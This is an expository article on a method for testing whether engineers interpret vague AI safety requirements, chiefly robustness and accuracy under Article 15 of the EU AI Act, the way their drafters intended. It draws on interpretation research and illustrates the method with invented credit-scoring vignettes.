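# Measuring whether engineers interpret AI safety requirements the way their drafters intended

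## Vague requirements, their drafters and their readers

AI safety requirements are written duties on the people who build or run AI systems. They appear in laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, in technical standards, and in AI companies' own published policies. Many use words like "appropriate", "adequate" or "severe", which an engineer has to turn into a test, a threshold or code before they can affect a product. Researchers can check whether engineers interpret these words as the drafters (the people who wrote or negotiated the text) intended by giving both groups the same cases and comparing their answers.

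Article 15 of the AI Act shows why the answers might differ. The Act puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout their life. Paragraph 4 adds that they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 that they must withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter how they work. The article sets no numerical level for any of these requirements. Paragraph 2 addresses how to measure the appropriate level, but it requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks, "as appropriate".

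### Three engineers and one credit scorer

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. Suppose a software firm sells a credit-scoring model to banks, and its engineers must ensure that the model is appropriately robust. The tests and figures in this example are invented, but each has a respectable basis.

An engineer with a machine-learning background takes robustness to mean coping with changes in the data. She trains the model on loans from 2019 to 2023, tests it on applicants from 2025, and passes it if its success at ranking defaulters below reliable payers falls by no more than 3%. This is the drift reading. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes robustness the same way, as how well a system works on examples distributed differently from its training data.

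Her colleague from the fraud team thinks of applicants and brokers who game the form. He alters the fields that an applicant controls, such as job title or how a debt is split between accounts, and passes the model if fewer than 1% of refusals become approvals. This reading also has support. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness under Article 15 to mean the ability to keep working as intended while people deliberately try to subvert the safeguards.

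A third engineer, who has spent ten years keeping bank software running, takes robustness to mean coping with outages. She tests the model by cutting the feed from the credit bureau, and passes it if every application then goes to a human. She can support this reading by citing paragraph 4, which names backup and fail-safe plans as ways of achieving robustness.

A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) collected definitions from across AI research and also found "robustness" used to mean robustness to errors in a model's parameters, robustness to swapped words in a text, and, in computer vision, plain performance on held-out test images. The definitions share the idea that small changes in input should cause small changes in output. They point out that nobody can test this until someone has decided which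 input changes to consider, which outputs to measure, and how small the changes must be.

"Accuracy" is also vague as a requirement, even though it has a standard definition in machine learning, the share of predictions that are correct. If 30 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 97% accurate but useless to a bank. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* about a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. They find four choices in "an appropriate level of accuracy": which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, what data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. None of these choices is purely technical. For instance, plain accuracy counts a missed defaulter and a wrongly refused applicant as equal errors, though the bank and the applicant are unlikely to consider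 them equal.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, rules and standards

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. If the credit scorer's ranking gets 40% worse in a year, its robustness is not appropriate, and if it gets 0.1% worse, no one will complain. Somewhere in between, competent people hesitate, and more information about the model does not help them. A sentence is ambiguous, by contrast, when it has two or more distinct meanings, as a demand for "accuracy" does if it could mean either the statistical metric or general fitness for the task. Asking the drafters which meaning they intended can settle an ambiguity, and for "accuracy" there is already an answer on record. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which defines accuracy as the capability to perform the intended task and separates it from "statistical accuracy". Asking the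 drafters where the boundary of a vague word lies may get no answer, because they may never have had a boundary in mind.

"Robustness" is harder to classify. It could have three meanings in Article 15, or one broad meaning that covers drift, manipulation and outages. If it has the broad meaning, each of the three engineers addressed only one part of the requirement. The text somewhat supports the broad meaning, since it deals with both faults and attacks. But it treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity and never mentions drift by name, and a loan applicant who games a form is not obviously one of the "unauthorised third parties" in paragraph 5.

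Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes the limit in advance, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a speed that suits the conditions, leaves it to judgement. (The documents that standards bodies publish are different, and are called "technical standards" here.) The first paragraph of Article 15 is a standard. The third is a rule that obliges providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and anyone can check that they have done so by opening the instructions.

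Drafters choose standards on purpose, most obviously for flexibility, since a single text has to cover exam grading, medical scanners and loans, and no one threshold would make sense for all three. In EU product law, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, legislators lay down only "essential requirements", which state the result to achieve or the risk to address, and leave the technical means to technical standards. This also helps keep the law from becoming outdated. The first draft of the AI Act had an annex listing the methods that counted as AI, and the final version replaced it with a technology-neutral definition based on the capability to "infer", which is more durable but harder to apply. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) recounts this history and then works through two realistic credit-scoring workflows to establish where, and how far, they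 infer. An engineer may therefore have to interpret one open phrase to learn whether the Act applies before interpreting others, such as "appropriate".

Of the reasons for vague wording, compromise is the hardest to document. Negotiators who cannot agree on a number can often agree on an adjective and leave the dispute to whoever applies it. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft of Article 15 under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors and faults; the enacted text has "as resilient as possible". The change is consistent with such a compromise, but comparing the two versions cannot show who wanted it or why. Readers also differ on whether there is a problem. The same paper praised the draft's wording on robustness and cybersecurity as close to what builders of such systems expect, while Tamponi and colleagues call the enacted provisions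 vague.

A vague requirement is not in itself a drafting mistake. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on a system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a skin-cancer detector and a credit scorer may well need different thresholds, and engineers who set different ones have read the text correctly. The problem arises when two engineers assess the same system with the same facts and reach opposite verdicts. EU product law is supposed to prevent this by making essential requirements precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even where no technical standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this approach has worked in many traditional product sectors but doubt that it will work as well for statistical models.

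### From drafter to regulator

The drafters of Article 15 are the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission has also asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk systems, including one on accuracy and robustness. A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. The committee members who write these standards therefore count as drafters here too, but outsiders see less of their work. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the complaint about this limited visibility with the Commission.

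An engineer at the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, adds the numbers. The provider must document and justify its accuracy metrics, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for relevant groups of people. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write that the engineer tends to reach for a benchmark and a threshold while the lawyer thinks about obligations and the state of the art, and that neither can easily verify the other's work. Checklists do not always help. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into questions for developers. Some are concrete, such as whether they have looked for EU-approved benchmarks, but another asks whether the design ensures "an appropriate level of accuracy", which repeats the adjective the engineer has to interpret.

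An assessor is anyone who judges compliance. For some products this is a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states in a recital that biometric systems are at present the only high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III that involve notified bodies. Credit scoring has no such outside check, so the firm that chose a reading of "robustness" also assesses its own model against that reading.

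The last reader is the regulator, a national market surveillance authority that can fine a provider up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk requirements. Its officials may be the first people outside the company to ask what "appropriate" meant, and by then the model may have scored applicants for years. Buscemi and colleagues argue that if this translation differs between countries, identical obligations will produce different regulation in practice, but they do not measure how much it differs.

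### Three gaps that look alike

When someone complains that "people read the requirement differently", the complaint can refer to any of three things.

Engineers may differ from each other. The degree to which they agree is convergence, and one can measure it without consulting a single drafter.

Engineers may interpret a requirement differently from its drafters. Measuring this difference requires a reference reading, which consists of the drafters' recorded answers to a set of test cases. Fidelity is how closely other readers' answers match the drafters'.

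Two texts may also use similar words but set different requirements, so engineers can report different things without misreading either text. The AI Act and EU data-protection law both require accuracy, but in data-protection law this means that the personal data a company holds on someone must be correct. Two engineers at the same bank can report unrelated "accuracy" figures, one under each law, and both be right. Training can't resolve this difference; someone has to change a text or link the two. The July amendment contains such a link for cybersecurity. High-risk systems that satisfy certain conditions of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, now count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

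Convergence and fidelity are the easiest of these to confuse, because agreement among engineers seems like evidence that they have read the requirement correctly. Suppose the drafters of Article 15 had recorded that robustness covers drift, manipulation and outages, and had judged four vignettes (short descriptions of a system) accordingly. Three engineers who had all learned from the same textbook that robustness covers only drift could agree with each other on all four vignettes and still disagree with the drafters.

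| The credit scorer in the vignette | All three engineers | Drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks later applicants well, resists gaming, sends cases to staff in an outage | Robust | Robust |
| Ranks later applicants well, but brokers can raise a score by splitting a debt | Robust | Not robust |
| Ranks later applicants well, but approves everyone in an outage | Robust | Not robust |
| Ranks later applicants badly | Not robust | Not robust |

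The engineers all agree with one another, so convergence is perfect, but their reading matches the drafters' intent in only two of four cases, the average result of tossing a coin. A survey of the engineers alone would have missed this low fidelity and made the requirement look clear.

The relation between the two measures is lopsided, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let two engineers give yes-or-no answers and disagree on a share *d* of the cases. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the drafters, so their average fidelity must lie between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2. If they disagree on 40% of cases, their average fidelity cannot exceed 80%, whatever the drafters meant. If they never disagree, it can be anything from 0 to 100%. A test with engineers alone, which is much cheaper, can therefore reveal trouble but can never rule it out. (All this assumes that the drafters had one answer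 to each case, which for a legislature is a large assumption.)

### What binds in December 2026

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment, which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and left its wording alone. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
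|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these and of the earlier rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, with Article 15, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring |
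| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, and wrote that timely guidance would reduce "the risk of divergent interpretation". Guidance is still scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard (a technical standard that carries the presumption of compliance), which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC were still developing the others.

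Even in December 2027, the duty will not apply to credit-scoring systems already on the market. They stay exempt from the high-risk rules until their design undergoes "significant changes", a phrase engineers will also have to interpret.

The prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 contain a judgement word that is already binding. They cover systems that are not intended for making intimate images but can foreseeably and reproducibly produce them, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training and content filters, but no figure for how much reduction is sufficient, so engineers at every company with an image generator now have to pick one.

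## Establishing what the drafters meant

Before testing any engineers, a researcher needs the drafters' answers to the test cases. Drafters are poor judges of their own wording, because people who read a phrase one way tend to assume that most others read it the same way. Asking them whether their text is clear and what it means would be quicker but less reliable.

### Why drafters cannot vouch for their own text

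Psychologists call this tendency false consensus bias. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, looked for it in insurance terms that courts had interpreted in conflicting ways. They recruited 120 people queuing at a park concession stand and gave each of them one of two stories. In the first, workers who test sandblasters fall ill from contaminated sand, and participants had to say whether "pollution" caused the injury. In the second, a ski lodge's dynamite damages a neighbour's house, and they had to say whether "earth movement" caused the damage. Participants answered yes, no or can't decide, then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. At a conference, 64 judges did the same, but estimated how many other judges would agree.

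| Who answered | Question | Answer | Share who gave it | Share they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Pollution? | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Laypeople | Pollution? | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople | Earth movement? | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Laypeople | Earth movement? | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges | Pollution? | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges | Pollution? | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges | Earth movement? | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
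| Judges | Earth movement? | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The judges expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree with them whichever answer they gave. Those who saw no earth movement were right, but only because about 70% of the judges happened to give that answer. Even the 27% of judges who couldn't decide about pollution thought 77% would be undecided too. A drafter's assurance that everyone will read a phrase her way is therefore very weak evidence that they will. Warning her about the bias is unlikely to help, since Solan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had been warned still showed it.

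Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment with 1,380 recruits and 46 sets of insurance stories. On the controversial stories, participants overestimated agreement by an average of 15 percentage points. The researchers had also written stories they thought the policy clearly covered and others they thought it clearly did not. On the first kind, 89% of participants gave the expected answer, but only 72% did on the second, and the researchers suspected that they had a false consensus bias themselves. Neither experiment tested people who draft laws, let alone AI laws. But Waldon and colleagues were in much the same position as drafters, and they misjudged their readers even though they had written the text and knew what answer they wanted.

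### Whom to ask and which records to trust

The best evidence on how legislative drafters work comes from the US Congress. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff in 2011 and 2012, asking each 171 questions. The sample was almost evenly split by party and by chamber, covered 26 committees, and included 28 lawyers from the Offices of Legislative Counsel, Congress's nonpartisan professional drafters. The researchers excluded elected members because members do not draft the text. The participants volunteered from a population of roughly 650. They were older than a comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools, so they may have known more about legal interpretation than the average drafter.

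The survey suggests that researchers would often fail to recover the drafters' meaning by applying canons, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret unclear statutes. One canon presumes that no word in a statute is redundant. Of the respondents, 62% knew it by name, but 18% said that it rarely applies and another 45% that it only sometimes does. They described adding redundant words to satisfy a senator or a lobby. In one bill that already covered "medical service providers", the drafters added "hospitals" to reassure stakeholders. A court that applied the canon could conclude that hospitals are not medical service providers, the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

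Courts also consult dictionaries, which more than half of the respondents said drafters never or rarely use. Their answers matched other canons more closely. For example, 71% said that the items in a statutory list always or often relate to one another, though 85% did not recognise the Latin name of the canon based on this idea, *noscitur a sociis*. The EU negotiates its laws differently, so these percentages do not carry over to the AI Act, but they are a good reason to ask its drafters how they used words instead of assuming.

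Staff also told Gluck and Bressman that policy staff often settle a bill's aims while Legislative Counsel write most of the words. A panel for Article 15 should likewise include both people who negotiated the policy and people who worked on the wording.

The survey also helps rank documents. About 70% of respondents said that committee reports supporting a bill, and reports from the conferences that reconcile the two chambers' versions, were very reliable. Only 14% said the same of supporters' floor speeches, and 7% of opponents'. The researchers had the impression that staff trusted the reports because they record a shared position. By that reasoning, the AI Act's recitals, which the institutions negotiated along with the articles, should count for more than a speech in Parliament or one government's negotiating note. Commission guidelines are also useful, but they come after the Act and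 from a body that did not adopt it.

### Collecting the answers

The researcher compiles the recitals, successive drafts, guidelines and any available negotiating records, and marks the passages relevant to each vignette. Five to ten drafters then judge the vignettes, first alone and then in a structured discussion.

A suitable format is Wideband Delphi, which Barry Boehm and John Farquhar developed in the 1970s for estimating the effort that software projects would take. Experts estimate privately, discuss their differences as a group, and then estimate again. In the usual version the group also meets before the first estimates. Here that meeting should deal only with procedure, because a senior negotiator who gives her view of a case at the start may anchor everyone else's. Adapted to a legal requirement, the steps are:

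1. A coordinator with no stake in the outcome gives each drafter the requirement and the vignettes, and explains the form.
2. Each drafter answers alone and in writing: complies, does not comply, or can't decide. She gives her reason and notes whether the negotiators discussed the point or she is settling it now for the first time.
3. The coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, together with the marked passages from the file.
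4. The drafters meet and discuss the vignettes on which they differ.
5. They answer those vignettes again, alone and anonymously.
6. The coordinator repeats steps 3 to 5 until the answers stop changing, or until the group has done a number of rounds fixed in advance.

On the form, researchers should ask each drafter for the reading that the negotiators agreed on, since a drafter who lost an argument in the negotiations may otherwise give the reading she wanted. They can also ask how many of the other drafters she expects to agree with her, which takes little extra effort and shows how much false consensus bias affects this group.

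The researcher should keep both the first and the final answers. The first answers show how clear the text was to the people who wrote it. The final answers are usually a better guess at what they meant, because someone may have remembered a compromise that the others had forgotten. But they may also show only that one drafter argued well. When experts judged 31 software requirements against HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, they initially disagreed on 12, which a record of only their final verdicts would have hidden. Engineers see only the text, so a low score against the final answers may reflect information that the drafters discussed but never wrote down.

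### Whether a legislature can mean anything

Many legal scholars would object that the procedure looks for an intention that does not exist. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) argues that several otherwise opposed schools of interpretation share the premise that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on the difficult questions that usually reach the courts. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle wrote that Congress is a "they", not an "it". The AI Act had hundreds of parliamentarians and 27 governments behind it, and few of them can have considered loan brokers who split a debt to raise a credit score.

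Some scholars reply that groups do have intentions. Gluck and Bressman quote Justice Stephen Breyer's remark that companies, partnerships and legislatures all "engage in intentional activities". According to New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, the legal philosopher Richard Ekins thinks it is a mistake even to try to add up individual legislators' intentions, and argues that the legislature acts intentionally as a group. Wright (2006), in *For all intents and purposes*, agrees that Congress has intentions when it enacts statutes, but warns against ascribing many other mental states to it.

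The objection may also be weaker for some texts than for others. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts that legislative intent is a fiction, but argues that this is because Congress lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation, not because it has many members. If that is right, a company's safety framework could have a single intended meaning, because the company can authorise a team to decide it.

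None of these replies establishes what the drafters intended in a particular vignette. As bodies, Parliament and the Council may well have intended high-risk systems to be robust without intending anything about debt-splitting. Of the congressional staff, 99% said that the need for consensus produces ambiguities in legislation, and 77% said that not knowing the best answer does. Where a requirement is ambiguous for either reason, there may be no intended meaning to recover, and the researcher has to choose a substitute.

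One substitute for the drafters' intent is the Act's stated purpose. An expert reads the recitals and decides which answer to each vignette best protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The study then measures whether engineers' answers serve the Act's aims as the expert understands them. This approach avoids attributing private thoughts to a legislature, but it adds another interpreter, and the aims may conflict because the Act is also meant to support innovation.

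The researcher can instead keep the whole distribution of the drafters' answers. If four of five drafters judge a system not robust, an engineer who agrees with the four scores 0.8 on that vignette and one who disagrees scores 0.2. This measures how closely engineers agree with the people who wrote the text, but it does not establish what Parliament as a whole intended. It is the most direct test of fidelity if the panel is reasonably representative of those who drafted the text.

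The researcher can instead put the vignettes to the authority that will enforce the requirement. The study then measures how well engineers predict enforcement, which is probably what a company at risk of a fine most wants to know. This choice has some support from drafters, since the congressional staff regarded agencies, more than courts, as the primary interpreters of statutes. But officials may depart from what the drafters meant, and the AI Act's national authorities may disagree with each other.

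The distribution of drafters' answers is the best main measure for a study of fidelity. Officials can judge the same vignettes to provide a separate score. If drafters and officials give opposite answers, an engineer cannot satisfy both, and more training in the text will not help.

### When the drafters split

An engineer gives one answer to each vignette, so she cannot match every drafter when they disagree. Her highest possible score on a vignette is the share of drafters who chose the most common answer, and her highest possible fidelity is the average of those shares. Suppose five drafters judge ten vignettes. They are unanimous on six, split four to one on three, and split three to two on the last. Her highest possible fidelity is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 10, or 90%.

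If the researcher scores each drafter against the other four, the average agreement is 100% on unanimous vignettes, 60% on those split four to one, and 40% on those split three to two, which comes to 82% overall. An engineer who scores 82% therefore agrees with the drafters as often as a typical drafter agrees with the others, and it would be wrong to report that she misread 18% of the cases.

A researcher may still want one correct answer per vignette. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) proposed settling contract disputes by surveying many people and adopting the meaning the majority chooses. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues add that a term should count as ambiguous if no meaning wins a clear majority. A study of AI requirements can apply this rule by setting the required majority before anyone answers, and scoring engineers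 as right or wrong only on vignettes where one answer reaches it.

The rule is less dependable with small panels. If five drafters each answered yes or no by coin toss, at least four would agree 37.5% of the time. With ten drafters and a threshold of eight, the figure falls to 11%. Contract surveys can recruit hundreds of consumers, but a given paragraph may have fewer than ten living negotiators. With a panel that small, a four-to-one result deserves much less trust than a unanimous one.

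The researcher should report the split vignettes separately rather than discard them, because they show where even the drafters disagree about what the text requires. The drafters' written reasons help explain the disagreement. If some drafters took "robustness" to include manipulation and others did not, the word is ambiguous. If they all included manipulation but disagreed about whether a 2% success rate for cheats is too high, "appropriate" is vague. An engineer who answers "can't decide" on these vignettes may have read the text better than one who is sure.

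### Missing, late and interested drafters

Some drafters will have died, changed jobs or promised confidentiality. Gluck and Bressman persuaded about one in five of their population to take part, far more than they had expected. If no drafter will answer, two or three lawyers can use the file of records to answer the vignettes independently, without seeing the engineers' answers. A study should call the result a reconstruction, since it records how outsiders read the drafters' papers. Even this may be difficult for technical standards, because outsiders see so little of the committees' work.

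In the congressional survey, 65% of respondents said that explanations of a statute are most reliable around the time of its passage. Some preferred those written just afterwards, "because then it's not about getting it through anymore", but one warned that "a really long delay is fishy". Parliament and the Council adopted Article 15 in 2024, so its drafters' memories are no longer fresh. The "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for image generators date from July 2026, so a researcher who wants fresh recollections should start there.

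A drafter who has changed her mind should give two dated answers, one for what the negotiators agreed at the time and one for what she thinks now. Only the first belongs in the reference reading. She can correct it if an old negotiating note reminds her of a compromise, but she should not change it because of an incident last month. The incident may show what the law ought to require, but it is not evidence of what the drafters meant.

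Drafters may also benefit from reinterpreting a requirement later, for instance if they now advise companies that it covers. This is normal for a company's own safety framework, because the drafters work for the company whose compliance is in question, and the company can explain its wording after the fact, as OpenAI has done. The simplest precaution is to collect the drafters' answers and deposit them with an outsider before anyone knows which models they will affect.

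A researcher can also test for self-interest directly. Solan and colleagues gave half of their laypeople a version in which "yes" made the insurer pay, and the other half a version in which "yes" meant it didn't have to. On pollution, 14 of 30 said yes in the first version and 13 of 30 in the second, so it made little difference whether the answer favored the insurer, but these readers had nothing to gain either way. A panel of drafters is too small to split like this, but each drafter can judge the same weakness twice, some weeks apart, once in her current employer's model and once in a competitor's.

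## Writing the test cases and choosing the engineers

No published study appears to have given AI safety requirements to working engineers and scored their answers against the drafters' own. A researcher who wants to run one has to borrow the method from other fields. The nearest example is from climate science, where psychologists compared readers' interpretations with definitions the drafters had published.

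### Readers against a published key

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attaches words such as "likely" to its findings and publishes a key that gives each word a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for instance, means more than 90%. The key serves as a reference reading, so the psychologists did not have to assemble a panel of drafters.

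Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 IPCC sentences, a few of them reworded, to 223 people around the University of Illinois. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the IPCC's authors intended and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's key to its probability words at any time, and some saw a range of numbers next to each word. The best estimates fell outside the key's ranges 53% of the time when the sentence had no numbers, and 41% of the time when it did. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

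The team later ran a larger version in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences, two for each of four words. One group had the key in a separate table, and the other saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

| Word | Meaning in the key | Answers within the key, numbers in a separate table | Answers within the key, numbers in the text |
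|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |
| All four | | 27% | 40% |

In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. Because people in so many countries made the same mistake, comparing their answers only with each other would have hidden much of it.

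The separate table did little good because few people looked at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants opened it one time in eight. They ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the key that US intelligence agencies use. Without any key, 59% of best estimates were in the right range. A link to the key raised this to 64%, and numbers in the text raised it to 82%. These scores may be higher than those for the IPCC's key partly because the intelligence key's ranges don't overlap, whereas anything "very likely" in the IPCC's key is also "likely".

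A low score can also result from a poorly set answer key. Budescu reports that his team redrew the IPCC's ranges to match how Americans use the words, then rescored the Australian and British answers. The share of those same answers that fell within the key rose from 26% to around 40%.

We can learn little about AI requirements from the percentages, because most of these readers were members of the public, engineers who read the AI Act for their jobs may take more care, and no table defines "appropriate". The design is more useful. A researcher can give one group of engineers Article 15 alone and another the article with the relevant recitals and guidance printed beside each paragraph, then compare their fidelity. A third group could get the guidance as a link, which is closer to how engineers will usually see it.

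### From a doubtful word to a test case

Article 15 has no key, so the researcher has to work out which words to test and what engineers might take them to mean. The steps are:

1. Several people with different training mark the words they find doubtful, without conferring.
2. The researcher interviews eight or ten engineers about how they would test each marked word, and lists the rival readings.
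3. She writes a base case and changes one feature at a time, choosing features on which the readings disagree.
4. She includes cases that should clearly comply and cases that clearly should not.
5. For each case, she asks for a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason.
6. She pilots the set on a few engineers who will not take part in the study, and corrects it before the drafters or anyone else answers.

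The first step needs more than one person, because readers notice different things. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 graduate students 50 minutes to mark and classify the ambiguities in 104 lines of a US rule on electronic health records (*Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, 2014). The students marked 33 ambiguities each on average, and vagueness was the most common of the six categories, but they often marked different things. They also judged whether each paragraph was free of ambiguity, and whether engineers should be able to build software that complied with it. They agreed little more than chance would produce on both questions, with kappa scores of 0.04 and 0.01, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

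Some of the differences followed the students' interests. Students who leaned towards policy or business marked 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as the technologists did, while the technologists marked 1.8 times as many missing details. One student noticed that "a predetermined time of inactivity", after which users are logged out, could mean a time of day, such as when the clinic closes. Massey and colleagues had studied the rule many times but missed several of the subtler ambiguities that students found. A researcher should therefore keep every word that anyone marks until the interviews show which ones matter.

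Massey and colleagues refused to score the students against experts, arguing that nobody has the authority to say whether a text is ambiguous to someone else. That is reasonable for ambiguity, but verdicts on whether a particular system complies can still be scored, because the drafters can judge compliance too.

Interviews with practitioners can provide competing readings of a requirement to use in the test cases. For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners in Germany in the summer of 2024. One wondered whether the human oversight required by the AI Act is "a 24/7 job" or whether someone could just look at a report on Mondays. This gives two vignettes about the same system, one with an operator on duty day and night and one with a weekly report. Another practitioner expected that two companies would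 assess the same facts differently. Vignettes can establish how often that happens, which interviews cannot do.

In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) asked eight experts in law, compliance and AI about explainability, which bears on the Act's requirement that users can interpret a system's output. Some pointed out that the term has no agreed definition, and several thought its meaning depends on the audience. One considered SHAP, a common tool that calculates each input's contribution to a result, too technical for most end users. For this requirement, the vignettes could give a loan officer either a SHAP chart or a plain sentence with the main reasons for a refusal.

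Both sets of interviews deal mainly with other parts of the Act, so "robustness" needs its own interviews. Engineers may well have interpretations of the term besides drift, manipulation and outages.

### Twelve versions of one credit scorer

Suppose the interviews produce only those three readings. All 12 vignettes can then describe the same bank, which uses a model to decide on personal loans of up to €10,000. In 80% of pairs made up of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the model normally gives the better score to the one who repaid. The engineer should assume this is accurate enough under normal conditions, because otherwise she may fail every version for its accuracy and reveal nothing about how she reads "robustness".

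Something then disturbs the model and affects 1,000 applications. Vignette 6 continues:

> Brokers start advising applicants to split their debts between several accounts. On the 1,000 applications affected, the model ranks 72% of pairs correctly. It still decides these applications without staff involvement. Does the system achieve an appropriate level of robustness?

The full set, with invented figures, is:

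| Vignette | Disturbance | Pairs ranked correctly | Who decides the affected applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drift: applicants' finances change | 79.9% | Model |
| 2 | Drift | 77.6% | Model |
| 3 | Drift | 72% | Model |
| 4 | Drift | 48% | Model |
| 5 | Manipulation: brokers split debts | 77.6% | Model |
| 6 | Manipulation | 72% | Model |
| 7 | Outage: the credit bureau's feed fails | 77.6% | Model |
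| 8 | Outage | 72% | Model |
| 9 | Drift | 72% | Staff |
| 10 | Manipulation | 72% | Staff |
| 11 | Outage | 72% | Staff |
| 12 | Drift | 48% | Staff |

**Size of the loss.** Vignettes 1 to 4 differ only in how much worse the model gets. The clear cases are vignette 1, where the model has barely changed, and vignette 4, where it does worse than a coin toss. Most engineers will switch from "complies" to "does not comply" somewhere between them. If an engineer rejects the 72% vignette and most drafters accept it, she reads "appropriate" more strictly than they do. If she rejects the 77.6% vignette but accepts the 72% one, she has probably misread one of them.

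Vignettes 3, 6 and 8 vary the kind of disturbance but keep the loss the same. An engineer who rejects the model when drift causes the loss but accepts it when manipulation does may think that "robustness" does not cover manipulation. Vignettes 2, 5 and 7 repeat the comparison with a smaller loss. If she accepts a small loss from manipulation but not a large one, she does count manipulation, and any disagreement with the drafters is about degree. The drafters would need to add a sentence on what the word covers to resolve the first kind of disagreement, and a threshold to resolve the second.

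**Fallback.** Vignettes 9, 10 and 11 match 3, 6 and 8, except that the system detects the problem and passes the applications to staff. If the fallback changes an engineer's verdict only for the outage, she probably sees it as a remedy for technical failures. If it changes all three verdicts, she is judging the whole lending process and not just the model. Vignette 12 tests whether she thinks a fallback can make up for a model that has stopped working.

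Combining every size, disturbance and fallback would take 24 vignettes. The shorter set leaves some questions open, such as whether a fallback matters when the loss is small, but the full set could tire the engineers. One student in the health-records exercise marked 55 ambiguities in the first 11 paragraphs and none in the last 12. The researcher should shuffle the order for each engineer, so that fatigue does not always affect the same vignettes and nobody sees the losses rise step by step.

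The clear cases can show whether participants are paying attention only if the correct answers really are clear. Waldon and colleagues misjudged how readers would answer the cases they thought were clear, so vignettes 1 and 4 should count as clear only if the drafters answer them unanimously.

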